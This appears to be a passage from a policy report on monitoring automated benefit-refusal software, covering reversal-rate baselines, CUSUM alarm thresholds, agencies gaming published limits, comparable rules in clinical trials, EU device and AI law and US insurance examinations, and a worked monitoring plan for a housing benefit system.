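The operator of a new system usually has some basis for fixing a limit before launch, but may object that any such limit is a guess because the system has no record.

A pilot gives the closest comparison if the full system works the same way. HMRC's Child Benefit rollout covered more years of travel than its pilot and moved the payroll check to the end, so a baseline from the pilot would have been too low. Exceeding that baseline would still have helped by prompting someone to ask what was different.

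If there was no pilot, the agency can use the reversal rate for the manual decisions that the software will replace. This is a reasonable standard because few people would accept software that does worse than the staff did. But if the staff were wrongly refusing many people, this baseline will allow the software to make as many mistakes. The old rate may also be a poor comparison if the mix of cases changes, for instance because the software handles the simple claims and leaves the rest to staff.

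The agency can also run the software alongside its staff for a few months, with only the staff decisions taking effect. Suppose the two disagree on 60 of 1,000 claims, and a senior reviewer finds that the software was wrong in 45 of them. The agency then knows about those mistakes before anyone has lost money. It won't learn how many people would have appealed, or find the cases where staff and software made the same mistake.

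A provisional limit can cover the first months, but it needs an end date or it will become permanent by neglect. Before basing the next limit on the reversal rate observed so far, the agency should audit a random sample of refusals to check that the early decisions were sound. Michigan's MiDAS system produced false fraud findings in bulk, and a baseline taken from its first six months would probably have treated them as normal.

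### Faults nobody predicted

A second objection is that a list of limits covers only the failures its authors imagined. This is true, and Green and colleagues give two medical examples. In Toronto, people at first linked a cluster of deaths on a newborn ward to a nurse, and only later discovered that new latex products in feeding tubes and bottles could have been responsible. On a similar ward in England, a statistician worked out the date deaths had started to rise, and a specialist recognised it as the date the hospital had changed its milk formula supplier.

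Nobody would have set a limit for deaths per formula supplier, but a limit on all deaths could have raised an alarm. A good record of dates helped find the cause. Software operators should log every change to rules, data suppliers, letters and staffing, even those that seem irrelevant.

Some faults produce no unusual count, so the operator also needs a way for people to start an investigation without one. No threshold had been reached when the employee at Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal noticed the seized tax refunds. The fixed rule should determine when the operator must investigate, but staff, advice centres and the monitor should be able to ask for an investigation at any time.

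An operator may treat the absence of an alarm as proof that its system works. If a claimant then finds an unlawful rule in the system, the operator may reply that reversals are within the agreed limit. The published plan should therefore state that a reversal count below the limit is never a reason to reject a specific complaint.

### Changing a limit fairly

Benefit rules change, courts issue new rulings and recessions bring in different claimants, so a threshold that suited the first year may be wrong by the third. The operator should be able to revise the threshold, but only for decisions made after the revision, and should publish its reasons.

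An agency that may change its threshold only for the future can still abuse that rule if its alarm uses a running total. Suppose its CUSUM stands at 4.8 against a threshold of 5, and it raises the threshold to 7 from tomorrow. This postpones an alarm that was one or two reversals away. The agency should instead keep the old total and threshold for refusals already made, and start a new total at zero, with the new threshold, for later ones.

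If the operator changes how it measures reversals, it should calculate both the old and new measures for a few months. If JPMorgan had done this openly, everyone receiving the new risk figure would also have seen that the old one was still over the limit. It also helps if whoever proposes the change hasn't seen the current count.

### Gaming a published limit

An operator that knows the alarm threshold can try to stay under it without fixing the system's errors. The easiest way is to settle strong appeals before anyone rules on them, as Australia's Department of Human Services tried to do in the Masterton case.

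Suppose 100 people appeal in a month and 40 of them should win. If the agency settles with 30 of the 40 before their hearings, reviewers will decide the other 70 appeals and reverse ten. The reversal rate is then 14 per cent, well below a baseline of 20 per cent. If the monitor counts settlements as reversals, the rate is 40 per cent. The agency can still settle early, which is good for the claimants, but doing so no longer lowers its reversal rate.

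Some settlements don't involve a mistake. An insurer may pay a doubtful claim for £50 because a hearing would cost £400. If it has always done this, a baseline that counts settlements already includes those payments. If it suddenly adopted this policy, the extra settlements would raise a false alarm, which the insurer could easily explain by showing that the sums were small.

Operators could also delay difficult appeals or make appealing harder. The monitor can detect delays by tracking how many appeals are pending, and barriers to appealing by auditing refusals that nobody appealed. It is better to publish the limit, even though secrecy would make it harder to game, because the operator or the monitor could change a secret limit without anyone noticing. The choice of files for audit should remain unpredictable.

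### Four existing rules

Medicine, insurance and EU law already have rules on setting limits in advance, but they differ in whether they require a numerical limit and in who chooses it.

Clinical trials come closest to the ideal. Under ICH E9, the international guideline on trial statistics, the protocol should describe the schedule and the stopping rule if researchers plan to look at the results before the end. The sponsor, often a drug company, has a stake in the outcome, but it must set the rule before there are any results, and ethics committees and regulators can object to the rule before the first patient enrols. An independent committee usually sees the interim results and advises whether to stop, while the sponsor doesn't know which treatment is doing better. Under one common rule, the committee recommends stopping early for benefit only if the p-value at an interim look is below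 0.1 per cent. The committee can depart from the rule, for example because of an unexpected side effect.

Article 88 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects, if it could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk. The manufacturer measures the increase against the frequency it foresaw in the device's documentation. Its surveillance plan must specify the observation period and the statistical method, and an annex to the Regulation also requires threshold values for reassessing the balance of benefit and risk.

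The Regulation therefore requires manufacturers to supply the numbers in advance. A manufacturer that expects 50 incidents a year can make an alarm less likely by predicting 80. But regulators can make their own assessment and require action, so they can at least challenge the prediction.

In the United States, state insurance regulators conduct market-conduct examinations to check how insurers treat their customers. Examiners draw a sample of files and count the errors. The handbook of the regulators' association, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, gives benchmark error rates of 7 per cent for claims and 10 per cent for most other practices. Insurers have no say in these rates, which avoids the problem with Article 88.

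How well a fixed percentage threshold protects against false alarms depends on the sample size. If an insurer gets 5 per cent of its claims wrong, a sample of 100 files has a 13 per cent chance of exceeding a 7 per cent benchmark. With 400 files, the chance is about 3 per cent. The benchmark can also hide a cluster, since an insurer with five errors in 100 files passes even if the same misread clause caused all five.

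Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, following a written monitoring plan. The provider is the organisation that develops a system or has it developed under its own name, so an agency that builds its own software is both provider and user. The article does not require a baseline, a threshold or a deadline for responding to an alarm.

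The Act originally required the European Commission to issue a binding template for these plans by February 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, replaced this requirement with one for guidance that includes a template, due by 2 September 2027. The Commission could still recommend thresholds in that guidance, but providers would not have to follow them.

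The amendment also postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. For uses such as deciding benefits and scoring credit, they now apply from 2 December 2027, three months after the guidance is due. Older systems are covered only if their design changes significantly after that date, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Software that only applies rules written by people may fall outside the Act, so a benefit calculator with a wrong rent table might never need a plan.

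The starting date of Article 72 is less clear for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists the article's monitoring duty as applying to them from 2 August 2026. The amendment does not postpone Article 72, but it postpones until August 2028 the rules that define which of these products are high-risk, so it is hard to see how the duty could work before then.

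| Rule | Number required in advance? | Who sets it | What happens when it is passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial stopping rules | Yes, if the trial has interim looks | Sponsor, with outside review | Independent committee advises whether to stop |
| Medical Device Regulation, Article 88 | Yes: an expected frequency and a method for judging increases | Manufacturer | Manufacturer reports to regulators, who can require action |
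| US market-conduct examinations | Yes: 7% for claims, 10% for most other practices | Regulators' association | Examiners report it, and the state can act |
| AI Act, Article 72 | No | Nobody, unless the provider chooses to | No set response |

A benefits agency could combine parts of these models. It knows its own system well enough to propose the thresholds, as a device manufacturer does, but someone outside the agency should approve them, and whoever monitors the number of reversals should also be independent of the agency.

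### A plan for one benefit system

Suppose an agency is about to introduce software that will refuse 4,000 housing benefit claims a month. It expects 5 per cent of the refused claimants to appeal, which gives 200 decided appeals a month. An independent monitor approves the following plan, and the agency publishes it before launch.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Unit counted | Each decided or settled appeal, dated by the original refusal. Settlements count as reversals. |
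| Baseline | A 20% reversal rate, from the last 1,000 appeals against manual decisions. Provisional for six months. |
| Smallest failure worth catching | A lasting rise to 30% |
| False-alarm limit | One false red alarm about every 18 months |
| Groups | One CUSUM for all appeals and one for each of eight reasons for refusal. Each new software version starts a new set. |
| Frequency of checks | After every appeal, with the figures published monthly |
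| Amber: a sum reaches 3 | The monitor reads the 20 latest reversed files within five working days. |
| Red: a sum reaches 5 | Staff check affected refusals before sending them, from the next working day. The monitor audits 100 unappealed refusals within five working days. |
| Fault confirmed: a shared cause, or at least 10 wrong refusals in the audit | The agency stops automatic refusals of the affected type within two working days and reopens earlier cases within 60. |
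| Fault not confirmed | The monitor publishes the audit within 20 working days, and the sum restarts at zero. |
| Revision | Once a year, for later refusals only, with reasons published 30 days ahead. No revision during an open alarm. |

Each sum is designed to detect a rise in the reversal rate from 20 to 30 per cent. It goes up by 0.405 when a decision is reversed and down by 0.134 when one is upheld. With a threshold of 5 and a reversal rate that stays at 20 per cent, a sum will produce a false alarm about once every 7,200 appeals, or once in three years for the sum that covers all appeals.

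The eight groups together contain the same 200 appeals a month, so their sums add about one more false alarm every three years. This assumes that each group has the same 20 per cent baseline. If the baselines differ, each group needs its own steps. False amber signals will occur about once every two months, but reading 20 files takes only about 40 hours.

If the overall reversal rate rises to 30 per cent, a red alarm triggers after about 150 appeals, or a little over three weeks. A single group with 25 appeals a month would need six months to provide the same evidence. But if a wrong rule pushes that group's reversal rate to 80 per cent, about 17 appeals, or three weeks, are enough.

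The baseline is the weakest part of the plan. It rests on only 1,000 appeals, so the true rate could be 22.5 per cent. At that rate, the main sum would give a false red alarm about every eight months instead of every three years. The baseline is therefore provisional. After six months the agency will have about 1,200 new appeals and can use them to re-estimate the rate, but only once an audit of 400 refusals has shown that the software isn't repeating a fault.

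An outside statistician should check the calculations before launch. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS publishes report on dealing with uncertainty in medical “murder” cases* calls for all parties in such trials to consult professional statisticians. An agency can do so before anyone has been harmed.

Suppose the agency installs a new version on 1 March with an outdated rent table. One in eight of its refusals is wrong because of the table, and the people affected appeal as often as everyone else and always win. The reversal rate is therefore 30 per cent. If every appeal takes six weeks, the first results arrive on about 12 April. On average, the amber signal comes on about 24 April and the red alarm on about 5 May. The audit has about a 98 per cent chance of confirming the fault, and the agency stops the refusals by 14 May. By then the software has wrongly refused about 1,200 people,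 more than half of them before the first appeal was decided.

The amber signal could shorten the delay. About eight of the 20 files the monitor reads would involve the same rent table, enough to identify the fault by 1 May. The agency would then have to stop the refusals by about 5 May, nine days sooner, which would spare about 150 people a refusal.
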